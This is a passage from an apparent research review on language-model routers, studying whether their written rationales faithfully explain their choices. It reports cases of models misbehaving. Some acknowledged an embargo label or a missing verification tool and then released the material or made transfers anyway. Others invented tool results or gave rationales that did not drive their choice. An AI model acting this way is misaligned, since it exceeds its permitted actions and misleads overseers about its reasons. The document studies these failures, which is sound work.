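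The model changed its choice only when the missing fact was added to the profile of the film it had rejected. The added sentence was false, but that doesn't affect the test, because the model's stated reason was only that the profile lacked the information. The new choice was also wrong, since the question isn't about *The Hole in the Wall*, but the test measures whether the choice responds to the stated reason, not whether the reason is good.

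Rastogi compared R1 with R2 across many items by counting those on which only one of the two edits moved the choice to the rejected candidate. In the first part of the largest run, only the missing fact did so on 25 items and only the irrelevant sentence on 7, for an odds ratio of 25/7 = 3.57. The table also compares R2 with R4, which use the same sentence in different places. The p-values are corrected for twelve comparisons, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

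| Part of the run | Missing fact against irrelevant sentence | p | Irrelevant sentence at the rejected candidate against elsewhere | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | 3.57 | 0.02 | 2.11 | 0.35 |
| Three other models, four candidates | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| First three models, six candidates | 2.13 | 0.15 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

The effect of the missing fact was significant only for the first set of models with four candidates. The second set may have had too little data to show the effect, since its 95 per cent interval, 0.61 to 4.59, includes the first set's ratio of 3.57. Even the significant effect was modest, with the missing fact producing 18 more switches than the irrelevant sentence in about 380 items, or just under 5 per cent. In the third of items where the two sentences were most alike in fluency, the ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

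In tests with six candidates, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to one candidate's profile. Models chose that candidate more often if they had named it as rejected than if they hadn't mentioned it. This is the strongest result, and it has nothing to do with the stated reason. It probably occurs because models name their second choice when they have to say which candidate they ruled out. Before any edit, they gave the rejected candidate about twice the probability of the unmentioned one, so a smaller change might be enough to make them choose it. Without these controls, an experimenter who supplied the missing fact could easily mistake the effect of editing the profile for the effect of the reason.

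About 32 per cent of the complaints that named a specific missing fact were also untrue, because the profile did contain that fact. An operator can check for this error without an experiment. For example, if a router writes that a tool's description doesn't mention currency conversion, the operator only has to read the description.

Rastogi's models gave their reasons after choosing, and mostly because he asked for them. They named a missing fact for 20.8 per cent of items without being asked and 72.5 per cent when asked. When he repeated a question, he did so in a new conversation that didn't include the model's earlier statement that a fact was missing. The experiment therefore tests whether the missing fact matters to the choice, but it can't show whether writing the reason had any effect.

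### The same test for reasons written first

When a model writes its reason before choosing, an experimenter can also change that reason and see whether the choice changes. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports such a test on 400 pairs of actions in ALFWorld, the household game also used to test ReAct. The trained model picked the better action 86.5 per cent of the time when it reasoned freely and 80.75 per cent of the time without a rationale. When the researchers inserted a plausible rationale for the wrong action, the model picked the better action 50.75 per cent of the time and followed the inserted rationale 28.25 per cent of the time. Before training, it had followed the inserted rationale 81.75 per cent of the time and picked the better action 2.25 per cent of the time.

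The untrained model's choices depended much more on the written reason than the trained model's did, so its text better predicts what it will do next. The trained model was safer because it could disregard a bad reason, but this also means an operator can't assume that its written reason determined the action.

Where the experimenter edits the reasoning also matters. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small grid, and repeatedly interrupted its reasoning to make it choose one of four moves. The move it finally made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its moves followed that reasoning. But its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, long before it wrote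 down a decision. Editing a late sentence might therefore have no effect, even though the earlier reasoning had determined the move.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one step of the reasoning with a contradictory one, then having the model regenerate all the later steps before it answers. Repeating this for each step would show which changes still affect the answer.

For a router, the two kinds of intervention can go together. Suppose the help desk's router rejects the small model because its description doesn't mention contracts, and chooses the large one. Let x be the original input and z this rationale. The experimenter adds a sentence about contracts to the small model's description, which gives x′, and the router writes a new rationale z′. The experimenter then combines each input with each rationale and records how often the router picks the small model. The results might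 look like this:

| Probability of choosing the small model | Original rationale z | New rationale z′ |
|---|---|---|
| Original description x | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Description with the added sentence x′ | 0.10 | 0.70 |

With these invented numbers, changing only the rationale raises the probability by 0.55, while changing only the description raises it by 0.05. The missing ability therefore affects the choice mainly through the reason the router writes. If the two resulting probabilities, 0.60 and 0.10, were swapped, the ability would matter just as much, but the written reason would have little influence. Bürger and colleagues tested one of these combinations in their thyroid experiment by adding a fact to the record while keeping the old reasoning.

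The router test would also need Rastogi's controls, which put an irrelevant sentence in the same description and both sentences in the description of a third model. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a more general version of the test. This version builds the altered request from the factors described as decisive in the reasoning, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The paper also suggests training models to pass this test.

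### True reasons that leave something out

A reason can be true and still mislead if another reason leads to the same result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family whose application for public housing fails under two US rules: the family has more than $100,000 in net assets, and it owns a home it could live in. Either is enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B had the rules and the application, and its explanation was that the family's assets were over the limit. That is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

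Arunkumar tested 20 models on explaining refusals by seven rule systems for computer access and public benefits. The models explained decisions made by fixed rules, not their own choices, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly which explanations would help. A reason here is a set of facts that guarantees refusal by itself and has no smaller part that does. Changing the facts an explanation cites can reverse the decision only if they include at least one changeable fact from every reason. The family's two reasons share no facts, so an explanation has to cite a changeable fact from each.

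The same problem arises when a router rejects a component for both its price and a missing ability. Suppose a supplier offers the help desk a new model at 2 cents per request, and the router predicts a quality of 0.60 because the model can't read attached contracts. With λ at 0.05, as in the invoice example, the mathematics model has the highest score, 0.86.

| Change to the new model | Predicted quality | Price (cents) | Score |
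|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Lower price | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Reads contracts | 0.91 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.4 | 0.89 |

A rationale that mentions only the price or only the contracts is true but incomplete. The supplier may cut its price by four fifths, or add the missing ability, and still not get the request, because it needs to make both changes.

This also limits what a failed intervention can show. An experimenter who lowers the price and sees no change might conclude that the router's remark about price was unfaithful, when the router would still have rejected the model for the missing ability. This may explain some of Rastogi's weak results. Llama, for example, had a much better reason to reject *The Hole in the Wall* than a missing date, since the question was about other films. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter has to vary the suspected reasons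 together as well as separately.

Omissions like these were common. When a refusal had several reasons, the share of explanations that could lead to a different decision ranged from 23 to 99 per cent, depending on the model. Frontier models reached at least 92 per cent, but did worse when there were four or more reasons. Of the explanations that fully covered at least one reason, 37 per cent would still have left the person with a refusal. Checking whether the stated reasons were true could not identify these cases, because these explanations also contained a true reason.

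Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of useful explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. Asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference. GPT-6 Luna, used as a judge, was good at spotting useless explanations when asked whether acting on them would work (AUROC 0.97), but poor when asked whether the reasons were correct (0.62). A router's developers could apply both findings by asking it for every reason it rejected a component, then testing whether it would choose the component if those reasons no longer applied.

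### The dispute over measuring faithfulness

In a position paper, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. Most of these tests change the input and watch the output, and the paper raises three problems with this:

- A model can give different answers and explanations when the same input is repeated, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
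- Tiny changes such as a missing comma can alter an answer, so a changed answer needn't mean that the edited fact mattered.
- A model may answer from general knowledge and ignore the edited text, or react to the fact that the edited text looks unnatural.

Good experiments can measure or reduce all three problems. Karvonen and colleagues drew 30 responses to each version of a prompt. Rastogi removed the randomness from the models' output, and the unedited question then produced the same choice in all 1,264 items. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a perfect predictor could do given that models' answers are inconsistent. For Qwen 3 32B, the limit on the normalized gain was 77.8 per cent, but its explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

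Rastogi addresses the second problem by using irrelevant sentences, and their large effect shows that Herrewijnen and colleagues are right to worry about it. The third problem is harder to rule out. Using cases from real data, as Mayne and colleagues did, keeps the text natural. But if a model ignores a fact that it described as decisive in its explanation, this is evidence against the explanation, not a flaw in the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can be read this way. Their objections therefore support using controls and repeated runs, but not giving up on interventions.

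*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared several common tests of faithfulness with labels that mark individual pieces of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On logic questions, the test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning scored between 6 and 30 for four models, and the test that cuts the reasoning short scored between −15 and 13. A developer who used either test to judge a particular rationale would often reach a different verdict from the label, but the low agreement doesn't show which is wrong.

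Some of the disagreement comes from using "faithful" to mean different things. Young's acknowledgement rates for hints varied with how responses were classified, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) shows one reason. When the hint was a user's opinion, an automatic pipeline counted 883 cases as faithful that a language model judged unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice. The pipeline checked for a mention of the hint, while the language model checked for signs that the answer depended on it. The two methods' faithfulness rates for the same model differed by up to 30.6 percentage points, enough to change which model appears most faithful.

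A program can misread which option a model chose. In 17.1 per cent of the responses he could check, Rastogi's first program for extracting the answer picked the option that the model had just rejected. That error would have made six of the twelve comparisons significant instead of four. Routers largely avoid this problem because they must name a component in a form that software can act on.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They hold that explanations must still be faithful, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. A faithful explanation can also be unhelpful. A supplier told only about the price has a true reason, but still can't win the request if something else also rules it out. A router's operator can test for both faithfulness and usefulness by making the change the rationale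 points to and rerunning the request, once with that change alone and once with the other likely obstacles also removed.

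## Requests that leave the right component open

Some requests give a router no good grounds for choosing one component over another. If a detail is missing and would change the choice, a good router asks for it. If several components would do equally well, it follows a stated rule, such as taking the cheapest, and records that it used the rule. If no component can do the job, it declines and explains what it lacks. Some of the systems described earlier cover parts of this. When2Call's labels separate tool calls from follow-up questions and refusals, and Pre-Route has a rule that sends ties to retrieval.

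### One request and five samples

Suppose a help-desk customer attaches a file and writes, "Check whether this contract is safe." A legal model could review the terms, or a security model could check the file for malicious code. The operator runs the router on this request five times, and each time it gives a confident-sounding rationale before choosing a model. In three runs, the rationale is that contracts can contain unfair terms, and the router chooses the legal model. In the other two, the rationale is that attachments can carry malware, and the router chooses the security model.

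In the notation used earlier, p(c | x, z) is close to 1 for every rationale z, because each one leads firmly to its own choice. The uncertainty is in p(z | x), the chance that the router writes one rationale and not the other, and a single rationale can't show it. A calibrated classifier would show it in one run, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4. (Calibrated means that a component scored at 0.6 is the right one about 60 per cent of the time.)

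Neither figure is fully reliable. If the router picks the legal model with probability 0.6, five samples will still all agree in 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 9 per cent of cases, and three samples will agree in 28 per cent. The split also measures how the router tends to choose, which may not match what customers mean. As for the classifier, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that calibrated confidence is difficult to obtain when models use tools.

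The operator also can't tell from a three-to-two split what to do about it. Suppose an answer is worth 0.9 if it suits the customer's purpose and 0.2 if it doesn't.

| Situation | One candidate | The other candidate | Best choice after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" means legally safe with probability 0.6 and free of malware with probability 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 | 0.90 |
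| Two legal models are equally good | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neither model can open the file | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The router's samples could split in any of these situations, but asking the customer a question helps only when "safe" has two meanings. Asking is worthwhile in that case if the loss from delay and annoyance is less than 0.28. The written reasons are more useful here than a classifier's scores, because someone who reads all five can see that they differ on what "safe" means and knows what to ask the customer.

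Variation between repeated runs helps predict errors. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. The models averaged 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question. Accuracy was 82 to 87 per cent on questions with at most two different sequences, and 41 to 65 per cent on those with four or more. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points but left 38 to 46 per cent of the questions unanswered. But HotpotQA questions have definite answers, so the variation reflects unreliable work more than ambiguous requests.

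A model's sampled responses can also agree and still be wrong. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, gave Qwen3-4B 1,184 requests that no available tool could handle and sampled eight responses to each, with thinking turned off. The model called a tool in some but not all of the responses for 143 requests (12 per cent), and in all eight for another 258 (22 per cent). An operator who looked only for disagreement between responses would have missed the failures on those 258 requests.

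### Asking before acting

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models hold back when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the model should act on one task and refuse or ask a question on the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so it can't score well by always acting or always refusing. Choosing at random whether to act would score at most 25 per cent. The table gives results for the three kinds of problem closest to a router's, with averages over 17 models calculated from the paper's figures.

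| Problem with the request | Average (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is ambiguous | 39 | 19 | 53 |
| A required detail is missing | 51 | 34 | 69 |
| The tools can't do the job | 67 | 38 | 97 |

Models were better at detecting an inadequate tool than an unclear request. Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted every task once, so the figures for individual models are rough. But the averages cover hundreds of attempts, and the best model on ambiguous actions still failed almost half the pairs.

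Some models described the problem and then acted anyway. GPT-5.4 read out a label marking material as confidential and under embargo, then produced the material. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made $500 transfers after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. A router could likewise note in its rationale that a request is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar gap in question answering, where models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

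Developers can prompt a model to ask for clarification. The prompts in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tell a model to reason step by step before acting, and to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details. Another approach, which grew out of work on limiting the tools shown to a model, uses software outside the model to decide whether to ask.

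### Showing one tool at a time

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave four language models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, with a registry of 100 simulated tools. The registry lists the information each tool requires and produces. Planning software uses these lists to find the shortest chain of tools that reaches the goal, then shows the model only the next tool in the chain. If the task is to move a dentist's appointment, the software first shows the model only the tool that searches for events, because the tool that updates an event requires the event's ID.

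| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed (%) | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83 | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 72 | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Five best keyword matches | 61 | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| All tools whose inputs are available | 65 | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Only the next tool in the shortest chain | 99 | 0.01 | 2,405 |

A short list did not help by itself, since the models did worse with five tools picked by keyword matching than with all 100 tools. When the list has one tool, the planner has already made the choice and the model only fills in the arguments. The planner's chain then accurately explains the choice, and an operator can read it without a rationale from the model.

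The 99 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because Babu and Iyer defined the tasks' goals and correct chains in the same terms that the planner uses. The benefit also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48 per cent of tasks with all the tools and 94 per cent with one tool at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way.

The planner needs to know the goal, which an ambiguous request doesn't settle. "Handle my dentist appointment" could mean finding it, moving it or cancelling it, and a planner with the wrong goal will choose the right tools for cancelling an appointment that the user wanted to move. Babu and Shukla (2026), in *GIST-CMTF*, therefore added a step that lists possible goals with a confidence score for each. In its simplest form, the system asks the user a question if

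p₁ < τ or p₁ − p₂ < δ

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest scores, and τ and δ are thresholds that the operator sets. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for the contract request, a system with τ at 0.7 would ask. With τ at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, it would send the contract to the legal model. Babu and Shukla recommend stricter thresholds for actions such as sending or deleting.

They tested this with seven models on 120 tasks. When the system always accepted the most likely goal, it pursued a wrong goal in 46.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous requests. When it could ask questions, this fell to 2.1 per cent, but it also asked a needless question in 16.8 per cent of runs on clear requests.

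Real requests would probably be harder. Babu and Shukla count vague verbs such as "handle" and "take care of" among the signs of ambiguity, and their ambiguous test requests use the same verbs. A request like "Check whether this contract is safe" is ambiguous without them. The system also chose from a prepared list of goals, so it never had to find a meaning its designers hadn't thought of.

### Equal candidates and hidden defaults

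When several components fit a request, small details can determine which one a model chooses. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) studied tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In two-tool comparisons with five models, they renamed one email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" and left everything else the same. The models chose that tool 1 to 10 per cent of the time. When the new name was "receiver", they chose it 35 to 51 per cent of the time.

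This preference may be sensible, because a field called "recipient_id" suggests that the tool takes an account number, while the request supplies an email address. If the rationale mentioned this mismatch, the operator would have a real reason for the preference and could easily fix the problem.

Choosing by list order is harder to defend. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools with identical descriptions. A tool's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher when it was listed first. In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually preferred the second tool. If a router behaves like this, five samples with the same list may all agree on a choice determined only by list order. Shuffling the list between samples would reveal the tie, and the random choice that Blankenstein and colleagues propose would break it openly.

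A router can also have its own biases about which models to recommend. In *LLM Routing as Reasoning*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) gave Grok 4.1 Fast a table of 25 OpenAI models that listed their prices, context windows and other attributes, but not their names. Grok also received details of the user's current model and an instruction such as "I want a cheaper model." It had to output a 1 for each model it recommended and a 0 for the rest.

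Nguyen and colleagues describe this task as a MaxSAT problem, which means finding the selection that best satisfies a set of weighted conditions. A precise instruction, such as a request for cheaper output prices, becomes a hard constraint: every recommended model must charge less for output than the current one. A vague instruction becomes one or more soft constraints, which are preferences with weights. Among the selections that meet the hard constraints, the best one maximises

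Σ_m x_m · (Σ_j w_j · s_mj − λ)

Here x_m is 1 if the router recommends model m, s_mj is 1 if that model satisfies preference j, w_j is the weight of the preference, and λ is the penalty for each model on the list. Suppose a low price has weight 2, speed has weight 1 and λ is 1.5. A cheap, slow model belongs on the list because it adds 0.5 to the total, but a fast, expensive one should be left off because it would subtract 0.5.

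Nguyen and colleagues used the formula to interpret the router's output, but the router did not run the calculation itself. The output fitted the formula well when the user stated a preference. Every model the router recommended met the condition, although its lists omitted 7 per cent of the qualifying models for precise instructions and 20 per cent for general ones. These results come from only 18 runs.

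Nguyen and colleagues also ran the router 218 times with "NONE" as the instruction. With no conditions to satisfy, a neutral router would recommend all the models or none of them. Grok recommended all 25 in 107 runs, but in the other 111 it recommended only some, and the same eight models stood out. The researchers fitted a formula to the selections using yes-or-no attributes of the models. The attributes with the most weight were a large maximum output, support for reasoning, a long context window, and the combination of reasoning with discounted prices for repeated input. According to the fitted weights, a model with all of these had about an 84 per cent chance of selection, compared with 14 per cent for a model with none of the attributes in the formula.

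The formula separated selected from unselected models with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the models within each run, so the selections were not random. The individual weights are less certain because there were only 25 models and the newer ones tend to have several of these features.

The prompt forbade any words in the output, so Grok gave no reasons. If it had, it might have written, "This model supports reasoning and long documents, so it suits your needs." The facts would be true, and those features may even have determined the choice. But the user stated no needs, so the sentence would present the router's default as a conclusion drawn from the request, and the user would not know there was a default to change. "You gave no preference, so I favoured models with reasoning and long outputs" would be accurate and would make it easier for the user to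 correct the default. It still would not show that the router recommends every model in about half of its runs.

It is unknown how often a router's rationale includes the possibility that another component might fit as well. Li and colleagues turned thinking off or to its lowest setting, Wang planned a test of reasoning traces but did not run it, and Mehta compared actions, not reasons. None of these studies sampled several rationales for the same ambiguous request and counted how many included that possibility. The claim that a single rationale hides this uncertainty is therefore inferred from how sampling works and from related evidence, such as the models that detected a problem and acted anyway.

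### When no component fits

Thinking before a choice might help a router notice when none of its tools can do the job. Ke and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, using three differently worded system prompts. A needless call is one made when no tool applies, and a missed call is a failure to use a tool the request requires.

| System prompt | Needless calls, no thinking (%) | Needless calls, thinking (%) | Missed calls, no thinking (%) | Missed calls, thinking (%) |
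|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 34.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 15.7 |
| Neutral | 29.7 | 0.7 | 17.3 | 19.1 |
| Directive | 26.0 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 20.2 |

Thinking almost eliminated needless calls with every prompt, but it also made the model miss more of the calls it should have made. Whether it helps overall depends on how many requests fit no tool. If both errors are equally bad, thinking reduces total errors with the guarded prompt only when at least 28 per cent of requests fit no tool. With the neutral prompt, 6 per cent is enough. A help desk whose tools cover nearly every customer request could therefore do worse with thinking on, even though the reasons for declining to call a tool might look prudent in the log.

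Ke and colleagues got a better result without written reasons. They trained detectors on a model's activations to predict each kind of error, and steered the model only when a detector predicted one. Averaged over six models, needless tool calls fell from 13.1 to 2.6 per cent, and correct use of required tools rose from 68.9 to 83.1 per cent. However, when building the detectors, they left out the requests on which a model's eight samples disagreed.

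In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) found that thinking had the opposite effect. They gave models requests that needed a missing tool, sometimes with an irrelevant one available, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. With an irrelevant tool present, Qwen3-8B misused or invented a tool 36.2 per cent of the time with thinking off and 56.8 per cent with thinking on. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 46.6 and 50.7 per cent.

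They also trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, with the same data and reward, but required only one to reason first. When no tools were available, the copy that reasoned invented one in 90.2 per cent of cases, against 41.4 per cent for the other copy and 34.8 per cent before training. The reasoning copy had learned the training task better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so part of the difference may come from a stronger habit of using tools.

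The two papers probably measured different things. With thinking off and an irrelevant tool present, Qwen3-8B failed in 36.2 per cent of cases according to Yin and colleagues, but in 1.1 per cent according to Ke and colleagues. Ke and colleagues counted a failure only if the model called a tool. Yin and colleagues had a language model judge the whole response, which can also catch a model that makes up a tool's result without calling anything. Thinking could reduce actual calls while increasing made-up results, and scoring the same responses both ways would show whether it does.

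## Routesplain and Topaz: explanations built from the quantities that decide

A language model that writes a rationale can still choose on other grounds. Two recent routers are designed to prevent this by computing the choice from quantities with names a person can understand, without first reasoning in words. Routesplain converts a request into concepts, such as the programming language, and chooses a model from those concepts alone. Topaz scores models on skills, chooses with a formula, and then uses a language model to turn the record of the calculation into text.

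### Routesplain's two stages

In *Routesplain* (2025), Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues built a router for programming requests. Suppose a user asks for help completing a PHP function that removes duplicates from a list. Two off-the-shelf embedding models turn the request into a list of numbers, x. A small neural network, h, converts x into scores for named concepts: the task, the natural language, the programming language, the domain (such as cryptography), the software libraries needed, and three measures of difficulty. The network sizes in the paper imply about 230 concepts.

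A second network, g, receives only the concept scores and rates each of 16 language models, and the request goes to the model with the highest rating. For the PHP function, this would probably be one of the Llama models, which solved more than 93 per cent of the PHP problems in the data.

Štorek and colleagues train the two networks separately. If zᵢ is the list of true concept labels for request i, the first network minimises

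Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), zᵢ)

where L is a penalty that grows as the predictions move away from the labels. The second network minimises

Σᵢ [ L(g(zᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · g(zᵢ) · cost(xᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ records which of the 16 models answered request i correctly, and the last term penalises high ratings for expensive models. The weight λ sets how much cost matters. The second network learns from the true labels zᵢ but uses the first network's predictions when it routes a real request.

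Routesplain's training includes the cost penalty, so a low rating can mean that a model is likely to fail, is expensive, or both. The operator can't tell which, and has to retrain the second network to change λ. SCOPE's utility formula keeps predicted success and cost separate, so its operator can see which of the two ruled a model out.

The 38,685 examples come from public benchmarks and cover eight tasks, such as completing code, repairing it and answering computer science questions, in 29 languages. Most of the concept labels come from the benchmarks' own tags. Štorek and colleagues ran all 16 models on every example, which cost about $1,640 according to the figures in their paper.

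### Accuracy with and without the concepts

The strongest black-box router in the comparison was a network that predicts the ratings directly from the same embedding. Štorek and colleagues trained it and Routesplain five times at each of 20 values of λ and measured how often the chosen model answered correctly. At every value, the two averages were within about 1.2 points of each other. The black-box router was significantly better at λ = 0 (63.46 against 62.27 per cent), λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4, and Routesplain was significantly better at λ = 3.

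With 20 comparisons, one such difference could easily arise by chance. But the black-box router had the higher average at all eight settings from λ = 0 to λ = 0.7, so restricting the router to named concepts probably reduces accuracy slightly when price matters least. This loss is small compared with the benefit of routing. At λ = 0.1, Routesplain was 8.52 points more accurate than always using GPT-4.1 and cost 39 per cent less.

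These results are weak evidence of how the router would handle new kinds of request, because the test examples came from the same benchmarks as the training examples. The computer science set contains about 410 questions, each in 29 languages. Unless the split kept all translations of a question together, the router was trained on most of these test questions in another language. The same would be true of the black-box router, so the comparison between them is still fair.

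### Difficulty as a forecast of failure

Štorek and colleagues call Routesplain's rationales faithful because the concepts it displays are the ones it uses to choose. This is true of the second stage, where the request can affect the choice only through the concept scores. With written rationales, the probability of a choice c can depend on both the request x and the rationale z, written p(c | x, z). For Routesplain, z is the set of concept scores, and the probability is p(c | z).

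An operator still has to do some work to get a reason from the 230 scores, because the second network combines them using learned weights. The operator can find out which scores mattered by changing them and rerunning that network, which takes a fraction of a millisecond.

The first stage remains a black box. An operator can check the score for PHP by looking at the code, but a difficulty score of 0.7 comes with no explanation of what makes the request difficult. Each request's training labels for difficulty are the shares of reasoning models, other models and all 16 models that failed on it. If a stronger model joined the pool, every request it could solve would be labelled less difficult, even though the request itself hadn't changed.

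The table shows how accuracy changed when Štorek and colleagues retrained the router without a group of concepts, and when they replaced a group's predicted scores with the true labels.

| Routing accuracy (%) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts, as predicted | 62.27 | 62.10 | 53.98 |
| Without difficulty | 61.45 | 61.28 | 48.43 |
| Without programming language | 60.43 | 60.76 | 51.08 |
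| True difficulty supplied | 66.32 | 65.89 | 57.02 |
| True programming language supplied | 62.27 | 62.13 | 53.98 |

When cost matters most, difficulty is the most important group, and removing it lowers accuracy by 5.55 points. This makes sense because saving money depends on predicting when a cheap model will be good enough. But the explanation for such a choice is then "most models would probably fail on this request", which is a forecast, like SCOPE's. An operator can't learn from it why the router predicts failure.

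Supplying the true difficulty raises accuracy by up to 4.05 points, and Štorek and colleagues conclude that predicting difficulty is the main bottleneck. The predictions could improve, since their average error is 0.176, or about three models in 16. However, the true labels also reveal part of the outcome. If all the reasoning models solved a test question and all the others failed, the true labels would be 0 for reasoning models and 1 for the rest, and a router given those labels could always pick a correct model. No router could have this information before the models answer, so even the best predictions could not achieve the full 4.05-point gain.

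Štorek and colleagues also tried standard measures of code complexity, such as the number of lines, instead of the failure rates. An operator could have checked these measures, but they did not improve routing.

### Changing only the programming language

To test whether people can steer the router, Štorek and colleagues created 1,000 lists of concept scores for each of five pairs of programming languages. Every list described a request in English to complete code, with no special domain or libraries and with random difficulty scores. They then changed only the programming language, for example from PHP to Rust. The router's probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language rose by an average of 37.03 percentage points.

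This is good evidence about the second stage. Someone who knows the concept scores can predict how the router will react to a change in one of them, which is a form of simulatability. But the experiment skips the first stage, because it starts from invented scores instead of requests. If a user rewrote a PHP request in Rust, the embedding would change, and the scores for difficulty and libraries might change along with the one for the language, so the 37 points don't measure how the whole router would respond.

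The same problem affects corrections. In the data, most of the cheaper models did much worse on questions in Wolof, so the first stage is likely to predict high difficulty when it detects Wolof. If it mistakes a French question for Wolof and an operator corrects only the language, the inflated difficulty score remains, and the router may still pick an expensive model.

### What a concept score can contain

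A predicted concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. One network scored each image for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network used only these scores to classify the digit as odd or even. The images included no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every image, and a network given only the true concept labels would be right half the time. The second network was right 69 per cent of the time.

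It could do this because the scores were continuous. They reflected how closely each image resembled a four or a five, which varies from digit to digit, and the second network had learned to use these small differences. Setting the scores to zero would have made them more accurate but destroyed the information the network was using.

The effect can be large. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that identify bird species from concepts such as beak shape. A simple classifier identified about 37 per cent of the birds when given the true annotations for each image, but 72 per cent when given predicted concept scores, although the network that produced the scores was not trained on species. The annotations are noisy, so part of the gap may come from legitimate visual evidence. But restricting the network to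 small patches of the image reduced accuracy to 43 per cent, which suggests that most of the extra information came from elsewhere in the image. Even the restricted network often based its scores for wings and tails on the head.

Routesplain's separate training protects it from the worst of this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, point out that leakage is impossible by definition if the two stages are trained independently and the concepts passed between them are strictly yes or no. Routesplain meets the first condition. Its second network never saw predicted scores in training so, unlike the digit network, it can't have learned a hidden code in them.

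The difficulty scores don't meet the second condition, because they can take any value from 0 to 1. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in an older image classifier whose final stage reads continuous scores. The larger problem in Routesplain, though, is the labels. Leakage normally means that a predicted score contains more information about the answer than the true label does. But the true difficulty label already describes which models failed, so the second stage learns to rely on it heavily, and the first stage can use anything in the embedding to predict it.

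The other concepts can have a weaker version of this problem. Routesplain identifies the task with 99.92 per cent accuracy, but the repair requests in the data all use one of two fixed templates, both containing the sentence "I produced the following code, but it does not work". The first stage could be detecting the template rather than the request for repair. A real user's request, such as pasted code followed by "why does this give me 7?", might get a different score for the same concept.

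### Two other routers with readable features

A router can display readable features without basing its choices on them alone. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) extracts features such as task type, domain and number of reasoning steps, but its network combines them with an embedding of the full text. Since the embedding also affects the ratings, the features may have little to do with a particular choice. At its most accurate setting, LLMRank achieved 89.2 per cent of the answer quality of a perfect router.

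Agrawal and Gupta say that LLMRank provides interpretable feature attributions (estimates of how much each feature contributed), but they illustrate this with a single example. LLMRank sent a multiple-choice question about bacteria to Mixtral, and the stated reasoning is that the question needs knowledge of biology. This doesn't explain why Mixtral was a better choice than the ten other models.

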